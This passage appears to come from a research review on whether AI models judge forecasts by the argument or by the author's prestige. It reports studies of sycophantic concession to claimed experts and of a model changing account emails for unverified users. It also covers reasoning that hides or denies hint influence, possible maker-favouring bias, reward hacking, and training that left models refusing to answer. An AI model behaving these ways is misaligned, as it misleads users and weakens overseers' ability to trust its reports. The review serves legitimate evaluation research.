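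Even then, the comparison wouldn't show what causes the bias. Finke and Casper consider three possibilities: the company trains its models to protect it, the bias is a side effect of something else in training, or a model develops the goal of protecting the company by itself. Training on documents written by employees, who may think well of their employer, could produce the bias as a side effect. Such documents could also contain evidence about unreleased systems, so a model trained on them might make forecasts that are both better informed and more biased.

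Comparisons between companies can't detect a bias that all their models share, and every AI company gains if people believe that AI is important and advancing fast. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models predicted salaries about 10% higher when a job had an AI-related title and all other details stayed the same. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes award, by about 28% more than they did for comparable computing programmes. Researchers can check those estimates against official figures, but nobody can yet check a forecast of when AI will outperform professionals. The agreement on a 10% risk across 33 developers is some evidence that models aren't each repeating their own company's view, but it doesn't rule out a bias they all share.

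Changes between releases of a model can also be evidence of bias. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok on questions about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in 8% or fewer of its first answers. Grok 4.3 took a position in its first answer to 34% of strongly liberal users, and it no longer adjusted its answers to suit liberals, though it still did so for conservatives. The change is in line with Musk's public statements, but the audit can't show what caused it. The case for bias would be stronger if a company moved its public forecast earlier without publishing new evidence, and its next model's forecast also moved earlier while those of rival models didn't.

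Asking an assistant to argue both sides is a poor test of whether its own views affect its advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, first made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions about subjects such as public policy, morals and software. All six could then argue for either side at nearly full strength. But when users said which way they leaned and asked for help thinking a question through, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when they had chosen the other side, and 16% of the time when they had chosen the same one. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't say it had a view of its own.

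None of those questions involved a forecast, but an assistant that argues equally well for 2028 and 2035 could still lean towards its maker's predicted date when the user asks for a single year. The user would learn more by asking for the year in several separate chats, each naming a different company.

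## Tests that separate an argument's merit from its author's prestige

Asking an assistant the same question in several chats, changing only the forecaster's name, measures how much the name affects the answer, but not whether it should. A better test also varies how much of the argument the assistant sees, because the name should count for less when the reasons are available.

### Changing the name and the argument separately

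Suppose researchers take the forecast that AI will outperform most professionals by the end of 2028 and write four prompts. Two contain only the forecast, and two add a full argument for it. In each pair, one prompt credits an eminent author and the other an unknown one. The table shows hypothetical answers from a model.

| What the model reads | Eminent author | Unknown author | Name effect (points) | Name effect (log-odds) |
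|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 30% | 12% | 18 | 1.15 |
| Claim with the full case | 34% | 31% | 3 | 0.14 |

The first log-odds figure is ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.12 / 0.88), which means the eminent name multiplies the odds by about 3.1 when the model has no other evidence. When the model has the full case, the name multiplies them by only 1.15, as screening off predicts. If the model gave weight to rank for its own sake, the name would multiply the odds by 3.1 in both rows, and the model's estimate would be 59% when the eminent author gave the full case.

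Adding the argument raises the unknown author's forecast from 12% to 31%, but the eminent author's only from 30% to 34%, perhaps because the model's 30% already reflected an assumption that an eminent author had good reasons. Researchers who tested only eminent authors would wrongly conclude that the argument hardly matters.

A small name effect in the second row doesn't prove that the model judged the case well, since it might have given similar answers after reading any forty pages. The researchers could plant an error that ruins the conclusion, such as a growth rate ten times too high, and run the two full-case prompts again. If the answers stay at 34% and 31%, the model is responding to the presence of an argument rather than its quality. If the estimate falls to 15% for the unknown author but only to 30% for the eminent one, the model is giving a bad argument more weight because of its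 author's name.

Some of the remaining name effect may be legitimate, because the eminent author could know things the text leaves out. The researchers can check this by stating in both full-case prompts that the author has no other information. If the model treats that statement as true, the name effect should shrink further.

If a test uses real names, the model may recognise the text's true author, as GPT-4o-mini did with six of ten disguised papers, or it may mark a statement down because it doesn't sound like the person credited. Invented authors avoid both problems, but they only test the effect of a job title, not of a reputation the model learned in training. A thorough test would use both real and invented names.

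The test would also need many answers to each prompt. If a model's answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 5 points, then with ten answers per prompt the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 3-point name effect could easily be noise. With a hundred answers per prompt, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. The researchers would need many essays as well, because a model might handle one essay unusually well.

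Some experiments described earlier used parts of this design. Qi and Lerman varied authority and evidence separately, but they tested health claims rather than forecasts. Howell and colleagues changed the names on complete papers but didn't compare them with bare claims. Betley and colleagues used an open forecast but changed only the company tagged in a post, not the post's author.

### Discerning or merely stubborn

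Someone with credentials may also tell a model that its answer is wrong. A good model changes its answer when the challenge is right and keeps it otherwise. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured this using signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

The method needs two rates. *H* is the share of correct challenges that the model gives way to, and *F* is the share of wrong ones. Discrimination, written d′, and readiness to concede, written *c*, are then

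d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.8) is 0.84, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean. The theory treats each challenge as producing some degree of conviction that the user is right, and assumes that the model gives way when this passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average conviction that correct and wrong challenges produce. *c* is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means that the model gives way easily.

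Suppose one model concedes to 80% of correct challenges and 30% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.37 (0.84 + 0.52) and a *c* of −0.16. Another concedes to 50% and 9%, which gives a d′ of 1.34 and a *c* of 0.67. The two models distinguish correct challenges from wrong ones about equally well, but the second is much less inclined to concede and rejects half of all valid corrections. A test that counted only concessions to wrong challenges would miss this and make the second model look three times as good.

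Small differences in d′ don't mean much, because the formula assumes that conviction follows bell curves of equal width for correct and wrong challenges, and Basta and colleagues didn't test that assumption. Simple subtraction would put the first model ahead, by 50 points to 41.

They tested seven models on questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. Each model answered every question four times, and they kept only the questions on which all four answers agreed. They then chose up to 150 that the model got right and 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user pushed for a wrong answer on the first set and the correct answer on the second, using the same words. The table shows what happened when the user claimed expertise, in statements ranging from "I work in this field" to "I'm one of the recognised authorities on this subject".

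| Model | Conceded to a wrong user | Conceded to a correct user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5% | 56% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 66% | 88% | 0.75 | −0.78 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 75% | 90% | 0.62 | −0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 92% | 0.48 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 99% | 0.23 | −2.00 |

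Llama gave way so often that its last two figures are unreliable. The two GPT-6 models would rank last if judged only by how often they accepted corrections, but they discriminated far better than the others.

GPT-6 Luna's ability to tell correct users from mistaken ones, measured by d′, changed very little under pressure. It stayed between 1.50 and 1.75 whether the user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook or repeated the same answer up to five times. But pressure made the model readier to concede to everyone. Its *c*, which is lower when the model concedes more readily, fell from 0.92 for simple disagreement to −0.13 for repetition.

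When users worded their claims more strongly, only Ministral 14B became significantly more likely to concede, and both GPT-6 models conceded less often. In the medical experiments described earlier, by contrast, answers shifted further as the endorser's rank rose. The results may differ because these users were vouching for themselves.

### Citations the model can't check

Users who cited a textbook gave its title and said it settled the point, but didn't report its contents. Five of the seven models conceded more often to these users than to users who simply disagreed. DeepSeek changed most, conceding to 97% of wrong users and 93% of correct ones, so it had no measurable ability to tell them apart.

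Citations also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling whether the user was right. This failure is more serious than it first appears because the cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that recognised *Gray's Anatomy for Students* but not its invented counterpart could have used that difference to do better. An assistant has even less to check when a user says that an unnamed report "settles" the 2028 question.

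The models did much better when they had something to check. In a second experiment, they played customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Five of the seven never made the change without that report, even when users claimed authority, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer in the first experiment. Ministral 3B made the change in 36% of the conversations where an unverified user claimed authority and in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. The clear rule, which a disputed forecast lacks, may have helped the models as much as the visible evidence did.

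### Telling a model to wait for evidence

Basta and colleagues also tried a remedy on three models. They used a system prompt to instruct each model to re-check its answer when a user insisted, claimed expertise or reported agreement, and to change the answer only if the re-check or a specific argument supported the change. If the user gave no reason, the model was to ask for one. The table shows the prompt's effect when users claimed expertise.

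| Model | Prompt | Conceded to a wrong user | Conceded to a correct user | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Standard | 7% | 61% | 1.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Wait for evidence | 1% | 32% | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Standard | 97% | 99% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wait for evidence | 11% | 38% | 0.93 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Standard | 62% | 88% | 0.84 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Wait for evidence | 78% | 87% | 0.33 |

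The instruction mostly made GPT-6 Luna and Llama less likely to change their answers. GPT-6 Luna almost stopped giving in to wrong users, but it also accepted only about half as many corrections as before. Llama got better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, partly because it had been conceding to nearly everyone. A one-line warning not to simply agree with the user raised Llama's d′ to 0.98, slightly higher than the longer instruction did. The longer instruction worked clearly better than the warning only when users cited textbooks. Ministral 3B became more likely to follow wrong experts, the opposite of the intended effect.

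The experiment was an unfavourable test of the instruction, though, because the simulated users never gave an argument, even if a model asked for their reasons as instructed. When GPT-6 Luna refused to change an answer on a stranger's word, it was therefore following the prompt, even when the stranger was right. The experiment shows how the instruction affects responses to bare assertions, but not whether it helps a model recognise a good argument. Basta and colleagues think better discrimination will probably take more than prompting, such as tools for verifying what users say.

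What d′ measures here is also somewhat uncertain. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder for it, so it may be less confident in those answers and change them more easily under any pressure. That would raise its d′ even if it couldn't recognise a valid correction.

Researchers could adapt the method to open forecasts by testing objections to an essay instead of answers about 2028. Half the objections would identify errors planted in the essay, and half would attack correct steps. Suppose a model accepts 80% of the sound objections and 30% of the false ones from an unknown critic, and 92% and 50% from an eminent one. The model is then about equally good at telling sound objections from false ones in both cases (d′ is 1.37 for the unknown critic and 1.41 for the eminent one), but it accepts objections more readily from the eminent critic (*c* falls from −0.16 to −0.70).

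### What resolved forecasts add

Forecasts with known outcomes can help show how much weight a name deserves, which none of these tests does. Suppose researchers collect many bare claims about events within the next year, and 40% of the eminent authors' claims come true but only 25% of the unknown authors' do. The difference in log-odds is 0.69. On those claims, a model gives eminent authors too much credit if its name effect is 1.15 and too little if it is zero.

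Outcomes can also show that a model gives too much weight to a certain kind of statement. On October 6, 2025, Donald Trump cut off diplomatic contact with Venezuela. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, gave Claude Opus 4.6 only research from that month and asked whether either government would confirm direct contact with the other by the end of the year. Opus gave this a 10% chance because it would take a "dramatic reversal" of Trump's decision. Trump phoned the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on November 21, and both men later confirmed the call.

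FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes two similar misses. The president of a Nigerian university union said the next stage of its strike would be total, with "no going back", and Opus put the chance of a full strike at 72%. At the same press conference, the union had said it still had to meet to decide when to begin, and the strike never happened. After the speaker of Lebanon's parliament declared that a US-led initiative had collapsed, Opus gave a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would announce direct talks. Civilians from the two countries were meeting by December 3. The three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.52 and 0.94, while answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

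Each speaker knew more than anyone else about their own side's intentions, and each had a reason to sound immovable. The executive in the two-forecast case is in a similar position. If a leader who is bargaining says "never" as often as one who means it, the word has a likelihood ratio near 1. Opus mentioned Trump's history of abrupt reversals but gave it too little weight.

FutureSearch picked these cases because they went badly, so they don't show how often Opus makes the mistake. Expert reviewers did list failing to recognise negotiating tactics as one of the main weaknesses in the strategic reasoning they examined. FutureSearch doesn't know whether the problem extends to ordinary chats, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The cases also can't show whether the speaker's rank caused the mistake. Researchers could test this by crediting the same declaration to a junior official.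 If Opus still answered 10%, its problem would be taking declarations literally, whoever made them.

### Accuracy by copying

A model can also forecast accurately by deferring to someone else. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many test questions come from public forecasting sites, and that a model can find people's predictions from those sites in its training text or through a search. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and a model that copied their odds would look as skilled as they were.

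Testing models on past events can also leak the answers. If a question set contains only questions that have already resolved, a model can sometimes infer an answer from the fact that the question has resolved. A forecaster who knew in 2025 that the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" had been settled could deduce that the answer was no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another could be answered this way. Search engines also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, though the date had no special political meaning until 2021.

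These leaks would spoil a test of how models judge arguments. Suppose a model reads two essays from 2023 about the Olympiad, one by a famous sceptic and one by an unknown optimist, and prefers the optimist's. That preference may reflect the quality of the reasoning, or it may reflect training data showing that AI reached gold-medal level in 2025. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions that are still open, then waiting for the answers.

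Copying is sometimes reasonable. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows forecasters such prices. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark (84%) scored worse than they would have by repeating the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. For the 2028 forecast, an assistant has no source with a comparable record to copy.

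In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested what models do with prices and news. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same search results and market prices for events that haven't happened yet. On a sample of 100 events, models did best with both prices and news and worst with neither. With prices alone they did almost as well on average as with both, though their results varied more. When market prices implied that an outcome was nearly certain, the models tended to give less extreme probabilities.

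Models also weighed the same sources differently. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same ten articles and prices that implied about a 74% chance for Madrid. GPT-4o lowered this to 70% because of Madrid's new coach and uncertain line-up. Gemini treated those problems as minor and raised it to 79%.

Yang and colleagues argue that the quality of sources matters more than their number. Their main example is a pair of near-identical questions about the price of Bitcoin, five days apart in July 2025, where adding search results helped on one date and hurt on the other. The example is weak support because they report in one passage that the results hurt on July 4 and helped on July 9, and in another that the reverse happened. They also describe the July 9 sources as the more coherent set, but the forecasts in it ranged from about $86,000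 to over $150,000. Prophet Arena doesn't change the names on its sources, so it can't separate the effect of a publication's prestige from the effect of what it reported.

### Experts known only by number

In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, Ren and Wang (2025) asked Qwen, an Alibaba model, to combine professional forecasters' new predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey. They gave the model each expert's forecasts for the previous three quarters along with the true values. The experts had numbers instead of names, so the model could judge them only by their records, not their prestige.

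A simple average of the experts' forecasts is hard to beat. For forecasts one year ahead, Qwen's combination had errors about 11% smaller than the average's. Two years ahead, the difference was about 6% and could have been chance. With DeepSeek in place of Qwen, the one-year improvement was about 8%, just short of significance. Its two-year forecasts were 13% worse than the average, which could also have been chance.

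The prompt told Qwen to use the experts' track records, to correct for experts who react late, and to use recent trends in the true values. When Ren and Wang removed any one of these three instructions, the improvement was no longer significant, so the result doesn't show that models can learn whom to trust from track records alone. Three quarters is also a very short record. The survey goes back to 1999 and the prompt stated which quarter to forecast, so Qwen may have remembered some of the answers from its training.

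### Models against professional forecasters

Models are now very close to the best human forecasters on short questions. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The table shows the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals', where zero is a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

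| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. Still, four of the professionals each beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so choosing good forecasters helped much more than adding mediocre ones.

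The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the Metaculus scores support it.

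Much of a language model's forecasting skill seems to depend on current information. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four Claude models, including Opus 4.6, only the wording of questions from a prediction market. The models' Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question a probability equal to the overall share that resolved "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Newer versions did no better than older ones. If a model's forecasts depend this heavily on what it reads, how it weighs sources matters a great deal.

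### From next month to 2050

All these scores come from questions that resolve soon. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used questions that resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked the bots 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A forecast for 2050 won't resolve for about 24 years.

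Good calibration on short questions is still some reason to trust a model on longer ones. A forecaster whose 90% predictions for next month come true half the time is unlikely to do better over the next two decades. On Prophet Arena, GPT-5's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the market. Yang and colleagues also found that models rarely give inconsistent answers to nested questions, such as a higher chance of Bitcoin passing $220,000 than $200,000. The same check works on AI timelines, because AI can't be more likely to outperform professionals by 2028 than by 2035.

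A forecaster can be consistent and wrong. Good calibration on questions about next month often depends on recent news, frequent precedents and a status quo that usually lasts, which a forecast for 2050 lacks. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on current forecasting benchmarks shows a general ability to forecast. People's track records aren't decisive either, since short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to how high a risk of catastrophe people predicted.

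Nobody can quickly test the calibration of long-range forecasts about AI. It takes about 130 independent outcomes to distinguish a forecaster whose 20% predictions come true 20% of the time from one whose 20% predictions come true 27% of the time, and whether AI outperforms professionals by 2028 is only one outcome. Splitting that question into 130 questions about different professions wouldn't help much, because a single surprise in AI progress would affect most of them. Researchers could learn more by saving today's models' forecasts for one, three and ten years ahead and checking how calibration changes over longer periods. The first useful results would arrive in 2027, but the ten-year results would describe models that nobody uses any more.

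### Whether the reasoning mentions the name

A model's written reasoning may not disclose that the author's fame played a part, although reading it would be simpler than running a test. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested for such disclosure by putting hints into questions. As Basta and colleagues summarise it, reasoning models often left the hint out of their reasoning, even when it was a statement that the user favoured an answer. Basta and colleagues also cite *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026), which found that models may deny using a hint when asked about it.

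Basta and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. After each conversation, they asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. When they had given up a correct answer, five of the seven models failed to acknowledge the user's influence in 9% of cases or fewer, but Ministral 14B failed in 16% and Ministral 8B in 31%. These figures are rough, because the three people who classified a sample of 100 explanations all agreed on only 65.

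Influence is also easier to admit in that setting because its cause was visible in the conversation. The model gave an answer, a user objected, and the model gave a different answer. When a famous name appears in the first prompt, there is no earlier answer for comparison. The only way to find out how the model would have answered under another name is to rerun the prompt with the name changed.

A model's written reasoning can still expose a mistake. In its forecast about the Nigerian strike, Opus listed the union president's declaration as its first piece of evidence, so a careful reader could have questioned that evidence before the outcome was known. But mentioning a name doesn't show how much it affected the estimate. A model might write that the author runs a major AI company and then ignore it, or leave it out and still raise its estimate by 18 points because of it.

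Researchers can combine the two methods to measure how often an assistant discloses the influence of an author's name. They would first find the essays on which changing the name moves the assistant's estimate by at least ten points, and then count those for which the assistant cites the author's standing as a reason. If it does so for 15 essays out of 60, a reader relying on the assistant's reasoning would miss the influence in the other 45.

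A name may also influence which arguments the model produces. After reading that a famous executive expects 2028, a model might list four reasons for an early date and one against, without mentioning the executive. Researchers could detect this by deleting all names from the reasoning and giving it to a fresh copy of the model. If the fresh copy gives a higher probability after reading the reasoning written for the famous author than the reasoning written for the unknown one, the name has changed the arguments.

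## Training and prompting models to judge the argument

Training an assistant to ignore famous names completely when it makes forecasts would go too far. A name should count for what it adds to the evidence the assistant already has, and it usually adds something. In the four-prompt test, the eminent author's name made a difference of 18 points when the model read only the claim and 3 points when it read the full case. A good remedy might correct the size of both effects, but it should keep the name's effect larger when the model reads only the claim.

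It also has to improve discrimination, not merely make the model slower to concede. Several well-known methods fail this test.

### Cues that are right half the time

In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google published an early remedy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They generated training examples in which an invented user's opinion about a claim had no connection with whether the claim was true. Such an opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the best policy is to ignore it. After training on these examples, the models repeated users' opinions less often.

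The weakness of this method is that a model learns to trust a cue only as much as the cue predicts the right answer in its training data. If users' opinions in that data are random, the model learns to give them no weight, even though real users are right more often than chance about many things.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They added a line to two-option exam questions saying, for example, that 90% of people chose a certain answer, and the crowd was right half the time. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, with a bonus for resisting a mistaken crowd and a penalty for following one. It got no bonus for agreeing with a crowd that was right. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on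 subjects it hadn't trained on.

| Cue added to the question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Crowd backs the wrong answer | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Crowd backs the right answer | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Authority backs the wrong answer | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Authority backs the right answer | 82.5% | 87.9% |

Accuracy rose in every row, but it also rose by 7.4 points with no cue at all, so much of the gain came from answering the questions better. A fairer measure of a cue's influence is the gap between accuracy when the cue is right and accuracy when it is wrong. For crowds, this gap shrank from 13.7 points to 8.6. For authorities, which the training never mentioned, it grew from 9.4 to 12.3, though a change that small could be noise. Other results suggest that the training gave some protection against mistaken authorities. When shown a mistaken authority,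 the model kept its original answer 72.9% of the time, up from 68.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, its accuracy rose by 16.5 points when the authority was mistaken, compared with 5 points when there was no cue.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on examples where the crowd was wrong, it learned to move away from whatever the crowd chose. It kept its original answer more often when the crowd was wrong (84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%) but less often when the crowd was right (71.2%, down from 90.4%).

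Training a model to imitate good answers had a different drawback. In a sample of 50 written explanations, 89% contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% used any relevant knowledge of the subject. In one, the model said it wouldn't let authority influence its judgement, then gave the authority's wrong answer without working through the physics. A developer who checks only whether an assistant promises to ignore prestige could miss this failure.

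### The same answer with and without the cue

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues describe two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). One trains the model to give the same answer with the cue as it gave without it, and the other trains the model's internal activations to match those it has without the cue. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such cues. Because the model supplies its own training targets, nobody has to write correct answers or keep them up to date.

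Consistency training can't distinguish good advice from bad, because it doesn't check whether the advice is correct. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the method on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using unsupported suggestions such as "I believe the answer is B" as cues. They then took questions that the models got wrong unaided and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

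This test is hard because nothing in "I believe the answer is B" shows whether the speaker is right, and the models had already failed these questions, so they had little to judge by. But the researchers also tried training targets that accounted for whether the cue was correct. In one version, they used the answer key to correct the model's target whenever the cue was right and the model was wrong. This mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of cue.

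The protection also depended on where the cue appeared. In training, the cue always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. An assistant with this weakness might resist a byline at the top of an essay but defer to the same name in a user's last sentence.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training suppressed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, but amplified sycophancy. Its explanation is that sycophantic behaviour varies less to begin with, so selecting for consistency tends to keep it.

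For forecasts, the main objection is that a name is sometimes relevant. Suppose again that 40% of eminent authors' bare claims come true and 25% of unknown authors' do. If a developer trains a model to be consistent by giving both the same probability, the best single figure for equal numbers of each is 32.5%, which is 7.5 points too low for the eminent authors and 7.5 too high for the unknown ones.

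Developers should therefore use consistency training only for differences that carry no information, such as which company is tagged in Gary Marcus's post, or how famous an author is when fame adds no evidence beyond the argument.

Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to disregard repetition of a single source. The models they tested had preferred a social media user's table to the government's when the user's table appeared twice. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and showed it each pair of conflicting tables once. The "student" saw the same pair with one table repeated, and training pushed its answer probabilities towards the teacher's. A smaller part of the training objective kept the student close to the teacher when nothing was repeated, so that it wouldn't lose its preferences between sources.

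The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when the model chose between a government table and one with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government's table. When it chose between the government and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and its preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. Telling other models to consider credibility and disregard repetition had also helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources.

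This is consistency training, and its target is well chosen because a second copy of one person's statement adds no evidence. An assistant that had learned to discount such copies should be less swayed by ten reports of one interview with the executive. It would still have to recognize that the reports share a source, which is harder when journalists have reworded the quotation than when a table is repeated word for word.

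### Good and bad persuasion together

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on cases where they should resist persuasion and cases where they should accept it. They had two small models debate trivia questions. On each turn, the speaker tried several approaches, such as arguing logically, appealing to emotion or claiming credibility, and the listener tried both accepting and resisting, which produced a tree of possible conversations. The researchers gave each reply a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it, so a reply could score well by leading to correct answers later in the conversation.

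The researchers then compared alternative replies to the same message and used preference optimisation to train models to prefer the higher-scoring one. Some pairs trained the models to keep their answer and others to change it. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B ended up with the right answer.

| Training | Someone argues against a correct answer | Someone argues against a wrong answer | Overall |
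|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training on resistance alone did great damage, partly because some of the resulting models refused to answer at all. Balanced training improved discrimination. If we count every wrong answer in the first column of results as giving way, d′, the measure of discrimination, rises from about 0.4 to 1.3, while readiness to concede changes little. The balanced model's accuracy also no longer fell sharply when a user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?", which had lowered the original model's accuracy from 73% to 40%.

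It is less clear that the models learned to judge arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined what determined whether the 8-billion-parameter version changed its answer. They could predict its choice 96% of the time from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference, which is encouraging, but the model may simply have been accepting whichever answer it already rated more probable. This works for trivia, where a model often has partial knowledge of the right answer. If it treated forecasts the same way, it would reject an essay arguing for a date it rated improbable, however good the reasoning was.

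### Training on stated reliability

Balanced training can still go wrong if the examples never show how reliable the source is. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist bare pressure and accept testimony, and varied how much weight the training gave to acceptance. As the model went from following 0% of reliable sources to following 97%, it went from rejecting 85% of worthless ones to rejecting none, and no setting did well on both. Before this training, the model followed 67% of reliable sources and rejected 52% of worthless ones, so the training reduced its ability to tell them apart.

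They then built examples in which the right response depends on comparing two probabilities. The model sees evidence that supports an answer with probability *p*. A source then gives the opposite answer and says that it is right with probability *r*. The model should switch only if *r* is greater than *p*. If *r* is 75%, for example, the model should switch when *p* is 70% but not when *p* is 80%, so it can't succeed by memorising which values of *r* to trust.

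After preference optimisation on these examples, the model made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64%, and the stronger its own evidence, the more reliable a source had to be to change its answer. When it was trained to imitate the correct responses instead, it made the right choice only 50% of the time. Preference optimisation also reduced the influence of prestige on the model. When the prompt described a senior expert whose audited accuracy was 50%, the model kept its answer 85% of the time, up from 44% before training.

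The trained model still deferred somewhat too little. It required sources to be about ten points more reliable than necessary, and it too rarely followed an anonymous commenter with 90% accuracy. It also relied too much on sources' claims about their own accuracy. When an independent audit gave one figure and the source claimed another, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. An executive could exploit this by announcing a 90% success rate. In practice, few forecasters state any figure, so the model would usually have to estimate their accuracy.

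### Learning from forecasts that resolve

Developers could teach a model to estimate reliability by rewarding it for accurate forecasts about real events. The model would read what various people had said about a question, give a probability, and receive a reward once the outcome was known. Suppose the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. If claims of a certain kind come true with frequency *q* and the model answers *p*, its average Brier score is

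q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If 40% of eminent authors' bare claims come true, the model gets the most reward by answering 40%. It loses reward by trusting them too much or too little, so this objective doesn't favour stubbornness, and no one has to decide in advance how much weight to give a chief executive's word. If the full argument makes the name irrelevant, the model gains nothing by responding to the name.

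The training signal is weak. Answering 50% when the right answer is 40% worsens the score by only 0.01 on average, while the score for a single forecast of 40% is either 0.16 or 0.36, depending on what happens. Reliably distinguishing sources that are right 40% of the time from sources that are right 25% of the time takes about 150 resolved claims from each kind. A model could learn how far to trust chief executives in general, but few individual executives will ever make 150 checkable predictions.

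Claims that resolve quickly are also an unrepresentative sample. An executive who says a product will launch in the spring is often right because the executive decides when it launches. A model rewarded on many such claims could learn that executives are excellent forecasters and give too much weight to an executive's prediction that AI will outperform professionals by 2028. Developers could reduce this error by separating claims about a company's own plans from claims about the world, but they would still have almost no long-range outcomes to train on.

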